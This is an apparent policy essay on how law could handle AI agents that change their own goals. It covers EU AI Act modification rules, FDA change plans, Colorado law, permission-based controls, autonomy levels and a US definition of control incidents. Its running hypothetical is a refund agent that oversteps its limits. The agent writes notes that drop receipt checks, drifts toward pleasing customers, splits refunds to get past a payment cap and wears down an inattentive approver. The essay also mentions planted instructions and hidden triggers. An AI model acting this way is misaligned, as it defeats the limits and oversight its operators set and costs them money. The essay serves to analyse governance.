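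Measurement is the difficult part. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an earlier OpenAI blueprint for US legislation and found that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement too permissive and impossible to measure. It suggests halting once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. That limit would be clearer, but it would measure the model's ability rather than what the model is trying to do.

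Other organisations want limits as well as measurements. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, the Future of Life Institute's policy director called for pressure on companies to limit it immediately, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). This demand is separate from the institute's advice to NIST, which dealt with agents in use. In November, OpenAI also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. None of these three proposals would settle what a shop should do about an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

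### Could, may or did

Anyone drafting a goal-change category has to decide which agents belong in it. It could cover agents that are able to change their goals, agents whose provider or deployer lets them, or agents that have already done so. The choice affects which versions of the refund agent the category includes.

| Version of the refund agent | Could | May | Did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prompt is locked and it keeps nothing between sessions | No | No | No |
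| It keeps notes, under orders never to alter the policy, and has obeyed | Yes | No | No |
| The shop lets it revise its whole prompt, but it has only shortened some sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| It keeps notes under the same orders, but a note it wrote now has it working to keep customers from leaving | Yes | No | Yes |
| The shop lets it revise its whole prompt, and it has replaced its stated goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

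The ISO/IEC definition uses the capability test, which an assessor can apply before anything goes wrong, but it is hard to determine everything an agent could do. An agent with no direct access to its prompt may be able to write a script that changes it, and a more capable model would find such workarounds more often. The test would also impose the same duties for the second agent in the table as for the fourth, which seems unfair to a shop whose agent has behaved properly.

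Permission is easier to check if it means access rights, because an engineer can read them in the system's settings. This definition also gives providers a good reason to lock the prompt. If permission only means what the instructions allow, the test misses the most important cases. The fourth agent in the table, for example, would fall outside the category because it changed its goal against orders. A provider could also take every agent out of the category by adding one sentence to the prompt that forbids goal changes.

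An event test, which applies once an agent has changed its goal, picks out the agents that people worry about. It needs a baseline, a way to detect the change and an agreed meaning of "goal", and the agent may have paid out a lot of money before anyone applies it. It can't support a ban on development like the one Mitchell and colleagues want, because an agent has to exist before it can change its goal. It could support a duty to suspend the agent, report the change and seek a new approval.

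None of the three tests covers retraining by the model's developer, which may change the goal the agent pursues even though the agent changed nothing. A drafter who cares about the approval should arguably cover retraining too, because it makes the shop's old test results just as outdated. The ISO/IEC definition would exclude it, since the change came from outside.

The tests also work fairly well together. A standard could require a baseline and a log for any agent that could change its goal, and require suspension and re-approval only for agents that did change it. The obedient note-keeper would avoid most of the burden, and there would still be evidence to examine if it stopped obeying.

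### Agents with memory

A capability test might cover nearly every agent with memory. The refund agent stopped itself from asking for receipts by storing one sentence, and an agent that can do that can also store a sentence about what its job is.

A stored fact can have the same effect as a stored instruction, because the model receives both as one body of text. The note "Asking for receipts causes complaints" is only a claim about customers, but it may be enough to stop the agent from asking. A category that counted only agents that can write instructions would leave out those that store harmless facts, such as a customer's preference for email, but it could also leave out agents whose stored facts change their behavior.

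Supporters could instead accept a broad category and keep its duties light, or grade agents by how much they can change. The *Agentic AI Security Capability Maturity Model* (2026) refers to a scoring system from OWASP, a software-security foundation, in which self-modification is one of five factors that raise a vulnerability's score. A score avoids the need for a sharp line. But a category that includes every agent with memory and requires only a log is a record-keeping rule that would work just as well without mentioning goals.

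To keep goals in the category, drafters would need to know which stored changes shift behaviour enough to matter. Finding out takes experiments, including one on "layered mutability" (change in the different layers of an agent) and others on agents that rewrite their own code.

### The label as advertising

A provider might also want its product in the category, because "self-improving" is appealing in marketing and "autonomous" sounds better than "fully automated". The ISO/IEC ladder strengthens this incentive by placing autonomy one step above full automation, which makes it look like an advance. A provider could then sell a refund agent that rewrites its own instructions as belonging to the most advanced class in an international standard. Mitchell and colleagues observe that marketing materials rarely distinguish levels of agent, so buyers might have little else to judge by.

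Demanding duties would make the label less attractive. Providers have little reason to advertise a system as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, partly because of the name and partly because of the duties attached to it. A goal-change category could likewise be kept separate from any ranking of achievement and named after the hazard, for example "agents with unapproved goal change". An event test would be the hardest to exploit, since few providers would advertise that an agent had abandoned the job its customer bought it for.

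A provider that had completed the duties might still advertise its product as a "certified self-modifying agent", and a shop might take this to mean that any change the agent made would be safe. A standard could reduce the confusion by requiring the certificate to list the changes the assessor tested. For the refund agent, the list might include edits to the wording of its replies but not to its payment limit.

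## The view that rules on changes after approval are enough

Product regulators already use something like a certificate that lists the changes an assessor has tested. They let manufacturers plan certain changes in advance and require a new assessment when a product changes in any other significant way. If these rules work for agents, legislators don't need to define "goal" or decide whether an agent has replaced one.

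The approach has practical advantages over a goal-change category. A rule on unplanned change can cover retraining by the model's developer, because it compares the system with its assessment, whoever made the change. It also requires no action for harmless edits, such as when the refund agent rewords its stated goal but still settles refunds exactly as before. And it can catch harmful changes that leave the goal intact, such as an update that makes the agent misread the dates on foreign receipts.

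Nannini and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that the AI Act already addresses, in principle, the risks that agents amplify, but they also give some of the best reasons to doubt that its rules on change are suited to agents.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act sets four conditions for a substantial modification:

1. There is a change to an AI system.
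2. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
4. It either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition doesn't restrict the kind of change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels regulation think tank, suggests that official guidance should cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and human oversight. Its examples include new tools and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, so editing a prompt could count even if the weights stay the same. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input, and all three have an interest in how often an update triggers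 a new assessment.

Whether a change was planned depends on what the provider wrote down at the start. A provider that describes many possible changes and assesses their risks will need fewer new assessments later. CERRE calls this a strategic choice and gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear for ordinary changes, such as when the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or when the vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer one.

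The compliance condition refers to the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Read literally, "affected" includes improvements, so even an update that made a system slightly more accurate might meet the condition. CERRE would count only significant effects on performance, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

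A modified intended purpose is the closest thing in the Act to a changed goal, and it resembles the "intended domain of use" in the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy. CERRE thinks a move from one listed high-risk use to another is presumably a substantial modification. It is less sure about a purpose that expands within a single listed use, such as when the retailer extends its tool from entry-level posts to every job it advertises.

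Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a third party made the change, Article 25 makes that party the provider. A shop that substantially modified a high-risk agent could therefore become responsible for the agent's documentation, testing and risk management.

### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) also contains an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Under this exception, a tool that ranks job applicants could retrain itself every month without anyone approving each new version.

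CERRE says the changes have to stay within the limits of the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes but doesn't specify how much detail is enough. A provider that wrote only "the agent will learn from customers" should presumably fail, and one that named the data, the frequency of retraining and the lowest acceptable accuracy should presumably pass, but many descriptions would fall between these two.

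It is also unclear whether an agent's notes to itself count as learning. A regulator who followed ISO/IEC's definition of continuous learning would exclude them. The question may not matter much, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

### The Blue Guide's test for software

The EU took the idea of substantial modification from its general rules on product safety. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022) explains those rules, and national authorities rely on it heavily although it isn't binding. As Nannini and colleagues summarise its test for software, an update creates a new product if three things are true:

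- The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. Suppose a boiler maker sends out an update that lets its boilers run at higher temperatures than it has assessed. The performance has changed, the risk has gone up and the maker has distributed the new version, so the new version needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE points out that the maker doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the update didn't change. Software updates that don't affect compliance may count as maintenance.

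Article 3(23) is broader in one respect, because it has no separate condition about risk. A new intended purpose is enough, even if the new use is no more dangerous than the old one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, has a definition with the same structure as Article 3(23). In draft guidance on that act, the Commission goes through examples of software updates and checks whether each one creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new way for an attacker to get in. CERRE recommends the same method for AI, but not the same thresholds, because the AI Act covers much more than security.

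### Three kinds of change while an agent runs

Nannini and colleagues divide the changes that can happen while an agent is running into three kinds.

Anticipated adaptation includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning from the text of the current session and retrieving documents to answer a question. These activities do not change the weights or the system's design. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented them, they are part of how the product works.

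Continuous learning after release changes the model itself, for example when the provider fine-tunes it on conversations with users. Any resulting change in behaviour may count as a substantial modification unless the conformity assessment covered such learning.

The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent's tool use or memory changes in ways nobody planned. If the provider can't detect and describe the drift, it can't tell whether the agent still matches the one it assessed.

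A memory file is hard to fit into this scheme. The refund agent's provider may well have documented that the agent keeps notes, which would make note-keeping a foreseen change, but it did not foresee the note that ended the receipt checks. It is unclear from Article 3(23) whether a provider must foresee only the mechanism or also what the mechanism produces. If foreseeing the mechanism were enough, a provider could exempt nearly every change an agent makes to itself by adding one sentence about memory to the documentation.

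Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market, because the burden of proof is on the provider. The provider has to show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after release. If the provider can't tell when the agent has left the range of behaviour it assessed, it can't show this, even if the agent has behaved well.

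They call this the current legal position, which was premature. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), and the law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The reasoning is still persuasive for once the requirements apply, though it is a legal interpretation and not a ruling.

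As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose treating an agent's running state as a series of versions. At set intervals, the provider would save the agent's list of tools, its memory and the rules in force. The provider would also monitor the agent's behaviour against the baseline and reassess the agent if it drifted past a threshold. For the refund agent, this could mean saving its prompt, notes and permissions every Sunday. If payments rose in March, an engineer could rerun the same requests with February's notes to see whether the notes were responsible. Without saved versions, the engineer couldn't distinguish a real change from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers. But Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that there are hardly any validated methods for evaluating agents, so a provider may save every version and still lack a reliable way to compare them.

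### Guidance and standards

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the substantial-modification rules. These were still forthcoming in June 2026, according to CERRE, although the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on changes in their behaviour at runtime.

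The harmonised standards were also late. Of the seven main drafts, only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry by early 2026. The other six were still confidential working drafts. The European standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. In September, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) still described both the standards and the supporting guidance as evolving.

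Providers therefore have mainly the text of the Act to help them decide whether an agent's new behaviour counts as a substantial modification. CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical software does. It also warns against a reading so broad that providers stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The project had input from companies that would pay for the assessments, but the worry is reasonable because a rule that delayed every security fix would make agents more dangerous.

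### Pre-approved change plans for medical devices

The United States has more experience with planned change, at least in medicine. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains. In 2019 the agency proposed a type of pre-approved plan for changes, called a "predetermined change control plan", and in 2022 Congress wrote such plans into law.

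The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The current version of the guidance (2025) keeps these three parts.

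The changes should be few, specific and testable. A manufacturer might retrain a model on more data of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to a device's indications (roughly, the conditions and patients it is for) too hard to assess in advance.

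The FDA will consider plans under which software updates itself, and plans under which copies of a device adapt differently to different hospitals or patients. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", for new intended uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model.

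A manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before making a significant change outside its plan. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

The developers of Fibresolve, an AI tool for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs, used such a plan to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data and compared its results for subgroups with the previous version's. Fibresolve was a locked device, so it did not learn between updates.

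Few manufacturers have followed this route. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University. Only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. In 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the cause.

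There is even less experience with anything like an agent. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) found that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model. Testing a lung-scan classifier against a fixed set of scans is much easier than testing an agent that can combine its tools in thousands of ways.

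Even so, the FDA's approach shows how a rule can exclude goal change without defining it. A plan for the refund agent could let it reword its replies or learn the return rules for a new type of product, with tests for each. The plan could not let the agent replace "settle refund requests" with "keep customers from leaving", because that would be a new intended use. A provider also couldn't write a plan vague enough to cover everything, because the FDA wants a specific test for each listed change. The EU could adopt the same condition to narrow the exception in Article 43(4).

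### Colorado's exception for planned learning

Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a similar exception. If a high-risk system changed because it continued to learn, the change was not an "intentional and substantial modification" as long as the deployer had determined it in advance, in an initial impact assessment, and the technical documentation included it.

The state repealed and replaced that statute in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the company x.AI delays it. It covers decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and insurance, so it would not cover an ordinary refund.

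Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions no exception for planned learning in the new law. The old exception relied on an impact assessment, which the legislature no longer requires. An exception may also be less necessary now, because a developer substantially modifies a system under the new definition only by making a deliberate change that materially alters its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Learning that does not materially alter that use is not a substantial modification, whether or not anyone planned it.

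Developers still have to tell deployers about important updates within a reasonable time. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the notice must cover, among other things, changes to the system's intended use, limitations and risk mitigation. This duty is much lighter than a new assessment, but a bank or an employer would at least learn that the tool it uses has changed since it was bought.

### The refund agent, fine-tuned on its own conversations

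The AI Act's full requirements, including the conformity assessment, apply only to high-risk systems. The refund agent is not normally high-risk, so Article 43(4) would not require a new assessment if its provider fine-tuned it on the agent's own conversations. Suppose the agent also decides which customers may pay by instalments. That use is high-risk, so the provider has had the whole agent assessed. Six months after release, the provider fine-tunes the agent's model on past conversations that customers rated highly.

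| Part of the Article 3(23) test | Result for the fine-tuned agent |
|---|---|
| A change to the system | Yes, because the weights are different |
| After release | Yes, because the shop has used the agent for six months |
| Not foreseen or planned | Yes, unless the initial assessment covered this fine-tuning and its limits |
| Compliance affected | Yes, if the agent has, for example, become clearly less accurate at judging who can pay |
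| Intended purpose modified | Probably not, because the provider still offers the agent for refunds and instalments |

If the fine-tuning was unplanned and accuracy fell, the provider needs a new conformity assessment. If the provider planned it and the results stayed within the documented limits, the exception for learning systems applies and the agent can stay in use. If the shop had arranged the fine-tuning itself and it was a substantial modification, the shop would have become the provider.

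The agent's goal has little effect on the test result. If fine-tuning has taught the agent to please customers, the test detects this only if compliance gets worse. If the agent pleases people mainly by being more polite, it passes, as it should.

But a real shift in the pursued goal can also be too small to matter under present conditions. An agent that leans slightly towards pleasing customers may stay within its accuracy limits while refunds are capped at 100 euros. If the shop later raises the cap to 1,000 euros, customers will have more reason to press for refunds, and the same leaning could become expensive. A provider could guard against this by testing the agent with higher caps and more insistent customers before anyone raises the cap. Article 3(23) does not specifically require such tests.

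### Changes without a date or an author

These rules are easy to apply to fine-tuning because somebody decides to do it and it happens on a particular day. Suppose instead that the refund agent writes two hundred notes over six months. Each note is reasonable on its own, but together they make the agent far more generous than the returns policy allows. No single note looks like a substantial modification, and the agent wrote them all, not a company.

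Nannini and colleagues think the Blue Guide's test fits such a case badly because its drafters had firmware updates and software patches in mind, and here there is no separate update to examine. The agent may have moved outside the range of behaviour covered by its risk assessment without anyone noticing when it did. It is also unclear whether anybody has "made available" a modified product when the same copy has been running all along. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

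The missing date is probably the easier problem to solve. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates, none of them substantial alone, add up to a substantial modification. With saved versions, the shop's provider could compare June's agent with January's and treat the whole difference as one change, even though no single event marks it. CERRE adds that regulators should weigh the benefit of these checks against the extra burden on providers. An agent that handles payments could also lose a lot of money between checks.

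The missing author matters because Article 25 places duties on whoever made the modification, and Colorado's new definition requires a deliberate change by a developer. When the agent writes the note, the change could be attributed to the model's developer, the provider, the shop or arguably the customer who prompted it. A legislator could settle this fairly simply by holding the provider responsible for any change its agent can make. Data-protection law already contains a similar principle. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority, in its February 2026 guidance on agents, held that an organisation that deploys an agent remains legally responsible despite the agent's autonomy.

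Naming a responsible party doesn't ensure that it knows about the change. CERRE notes that the AI Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider with many customers may see little of what they do with its product. Khan and Saeed point out that the developer of an underlying model may also retrain it, so that a medical system behaves differently although the hospital using it did nothing. The hospital and its patients may not find out.

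Interactions between systems cause similar trouble. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms afterwards. The provider of the scoring system lawfully recalibrates it under a pre-approved plan. The alarms may then work less well, because the new scores differ from those used to test the alarm system. Nobody has changed the alarm system, and the change to the scoring system was planned, so it is hard to say which of them has undergone a substantial modification.

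The largest gap concerns agents that did not start out as high-risk. Article 25 also covers anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as a company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. CERRE considers this provision poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a person's decision. Suppose the ordinary refund agent, which nobody approved for credit decisions, starts offering instalments to customers it judges likely to pay. It has entered a high-risk area, but it never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare it with. The provider had no reason to keep a baseline under the rules on substantial modification, since they apply only to systems that are already high-risk.

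## The view that rules should follow actions and permissions

On this view, regulators should classify agents by the actions they can take and the people those actions affect, not by their goals. Such a rule would need no baseline to deal with a refund agent that starts offering instalments, because judging who is likely to pay is a high-risk use whether the agent has changed its goal, misread its instructions or found a new way to serve the shop.

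The main advantage of basing rules on actions and permissions is that both can be checked. Payments appear in bank records, and an engineer can list an agent's tools before release, but an observer can only infer an agent's goals. Such rules also address harm directly, since a customer wrongly refused credit is harmed even if the agent was pursuing its assigned goal. People who disagree about whether AI systems change their own goals can still agree on a rule about payments.

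### Nine categories of agent

Nannini and colleagues note that most agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend instead on its domain, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. They sort common uses into nine categories on this basis.

| Category | Typical actions | Main consequences in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, looks up orders, pays refunds | Transparency and data protection; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
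| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency; product cybersecurity rules if the code goes into digital products |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Data protection; high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts outreach, publishes posts, runs campaigns | Transparency, labelling of synthetic content, rules on profiling |
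| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency and copyright |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts and patches systems | Cybersecurity duties for essential services; high-risk in critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises patient records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk if it counts as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Drafts emails, books travel | Transparency and data protection |

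An agent that screens CVs needs a conformity assessment, while one that summarises meeting notes mainly has to meet transparency duties, even if both run on the same model. Nannini and colleagues therefore describe the provider's basic task as listing everything the agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider checks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector.

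Before releasing the refund agent, its provider should check what else the payment service can do, including functions nobody plans to use. If the service can set up instalments, the provider could block that function or prepare for the high-risk duties. Nannini and colleagues give similar advice to companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms and can't predict what customers will do with them. These companies should either rule out sensitive uses, both in the contract and technically, or design for the strictest duties they can foresee.

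Nannini and colleagues go further and write that only an agent's external effects determine which laws apply, never its internal architecture. They base this on eight scenarios, each about a different EU law other than the AI Act. "Never" is too strong, even by their own account of the law. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold based on how the model was made, not on its effects. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a coding agent sold as installable software but may not cover the same agent offered purely as a web service.

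The paper's conclusion that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't lawfully go on the market also fits awkwardly with this claim, because whether a provider can trace drift depends heavily on the agent's internal design. The two positions are compatible if an agent's external effects determine which duties apply and its internal design determines whether the provider can meet them. This is probably the best reading of the paper, but it means that an inspector still has to examine the agent's internal design.

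Classifying systems by their effects also reveals a gap in the rules for the ordinary refund agent. The EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software that is not part of a physical product, and the Cyber Resilience Act deals with security. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no current EU regime requires an agent outside the high-risk class to be safe in normal operation before it goes on sale. The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, but only after it has caused damage.

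### Permissions that the model can't override

If actions are what matter, a regulator can also control them directly through permissions. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may ignore it or an attacker may trick the model into ignoring it. An agent that summarises emails should have read-only access to the inbox, so that it can't send or delete anything, whatever its prompt says. A stricter version gives the agent credentials for one action at a time.

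Some combinations of permissions are riskier than others. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority has adopted a "rule of 2", which security specialists developed against attacks through planted instructions. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of the following abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. The refund agent arguably does all three, since it reads messages from strangers, sees order records and pays out money. To comply, the shop would have to remove one of these abilities or bring back a clerk, whatever the agent's goal was.

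Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, want the law itself to concentrate on such controls. They are postgraduate researchers in law and engineering who compared eleven descriptions of agents, mostly from governments and international bodies, with technical documentation from six developers. They conclude that regulators should address four things:

- system prompts
- the permissions on an agent's interfaces with other software
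- sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment
- orchestration code, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools

Supporters of this view describe an agent as a loop. The model produces text, and the orchestration code reads part of that text as a command, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until some condition ends it. Developers decide which commands the code will accept, so a regulator can inspect those decisions.

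Osmond and Jego argue that official descriptions distract from actions and permissions by treating agents like people. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego reply that this can happen only if a developer has failed to restrict access. This correction is useful because it points inspectors to something a developer can fix. But they also write that the system prompt strictly bounds an agent's behaviour, and Nannini and colleagues are more convincing on this point.

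Osmond and Jego also reject the idea that deployed agents learn. The model's weights normally stay frozen, and what looks like memory is stored text that the software puts back into the context. So they warn against requiring a new certificate whenever an agent seems to have evolved, because such a rule would govern a "self-modifying actor that does not exist".

Osmond and Jego are right about the weights in a standard deployment, but their conclusion doesn't follow. The refund agent's note about receipts changed how the agent treated the next customer, even though its weights stayed the same. Osmond and Jego themselves want regulators to look at the whole arrangement of prompts, code and permissions, and they criticise official bodies for confusing the model with the agent. If the whole arrangement counts, so does stored text, and an agent that writes such text has changed the system. They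 also want scrutiny of the developer's decisions about what to store and retrieve, which would cover the decision to let the refund agent keep notes but not necessarily the note it wrote.

### Classifying agents by degree of autonomy

Rules can also leave goals aside by depending on how much an agent does without a person. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses this measure to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. It bases its approach on British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for the way it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. For civil claims, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then claim against whoever was best placed to prevent the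 harm.

Interface grades agents from 1 to 5 by the range of their functions, by who decides when and how they act, and by their access to outside tools. The less control users have, the more liability moves to developers, including both the company that developed the model and the company that built the agent around it. This would give developers a reason to add controls. A provider that faced a higher standard of care at Level 5 might prefer to sell a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before making a payment.

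Interface's brief is inconsistent about when liability starts to shift, which is at Level 3 in the summary, while in the main text Interface expects users to be liable at Levels 1 to 3 and developers to take on more liability at Levels 4 and 5. Interface also acknowledges that the levels are hard to measure, and that British cars need official authorisation while agents don't. It warns that shops might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they thought they would escape liability, so it would keep some responsibility with users at every level.

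*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the shop, with a clerk as the user.

| Level | User's role | The clerk's part in refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs each case and asks the agent to find an order or draft a reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the queue with the agent and can take over any case |
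| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice when the agent asks and can request changes, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off refunds above 100 euros and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is or how many tools it has. A program that can only do arithmetic may run all day without supervision, while a very capable agent with many tools may have to ask for approval before every step. The shop could therefore move its agent from Level 5 to Level 3 without changing the model.

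This scheme is an awkward fit for customer service. It defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a refund is the customer. Taken literally, this definition means a Level 4 refund agent would ask the customer to approve the refund. The levels work for the shop only if "user" means the person with authority over the agent.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an independent body with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level, and the body would test this. They sketch a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds, it counts as Level 5, and if not, a person helps a little more in each round until it succeeds. The score doesn't show whether an agent needed help because its designers made it ask or because it isn't very good.

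The certificate would apply to a particular model, prompt, set of tools and working environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. The rules on substantial modification work similarly. If the refund agent rewrote its own prompt, the shop would presumably need to renew the certificate, whether or not the agent's goal had changed. Feng and colleagues don't list memory among their examples of what a certificate covers, so it is less clear whether a new note in the agent's memory would also require renewal.

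*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to sort agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. But the same number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI becomes a collaborator at Level 3, while in the scheme of Feng and colleagues the user is a collaborator at Level 2. A law that referred to "Level 3 agents" would have to name its scale.

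Osmond and Jego consider all such levels a fallacy. In their view, a model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools, and this is a difference in kind. That is a fair objection to putting a chatbot and a payment agent on one scale. It is a weaker objection to ranking agents against each other, because Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before a command runs. A shop can require that step for every payment, for large ones or for none, so agents can have different degrees of autonomy.

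An agent's level doesn't show what goal it is pursuing. A Level 1 agent can give a clerk slanted advice even if a Level 5 agent applies the returns policy perfectly. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent whose aim conflicts with its user's might gradually persuade an approver who has stopped paying attention to allow risky actions. The agent would still be classed as Level 4, even though the clerk was approving everything.

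### The definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined an event that fits this view closely, the "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The term comes from their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

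The definition has three parts:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

These limits may be explicit or implicit. An event can be an incident even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

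The definition describes an event, so an investigator can apply it without deciding what the agent was trying to achieve. In the refund agent's case, the investigator needs to know what the payment limit was, whether the agent got around it and whether anybody told it to, but not whether it wanted to help a customer or had some new aim. NIST, NSA and CISA also give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so the idea is not limited to hacking.

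According to a footnote, an agent's actions count as instructed if they result from instructions an outsider planted in something the agent reads, or from a hidden trigger somebody deliberately built into the model. Such actions are not treated as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, if a fraudster hides text in an email telling the refund agent to split a large refund into small payments, the agent has followed an instruction, though not one from the shop. If the agent splits the refund on its own initiative, that may be a control incident, even though the shop loses the same amount.

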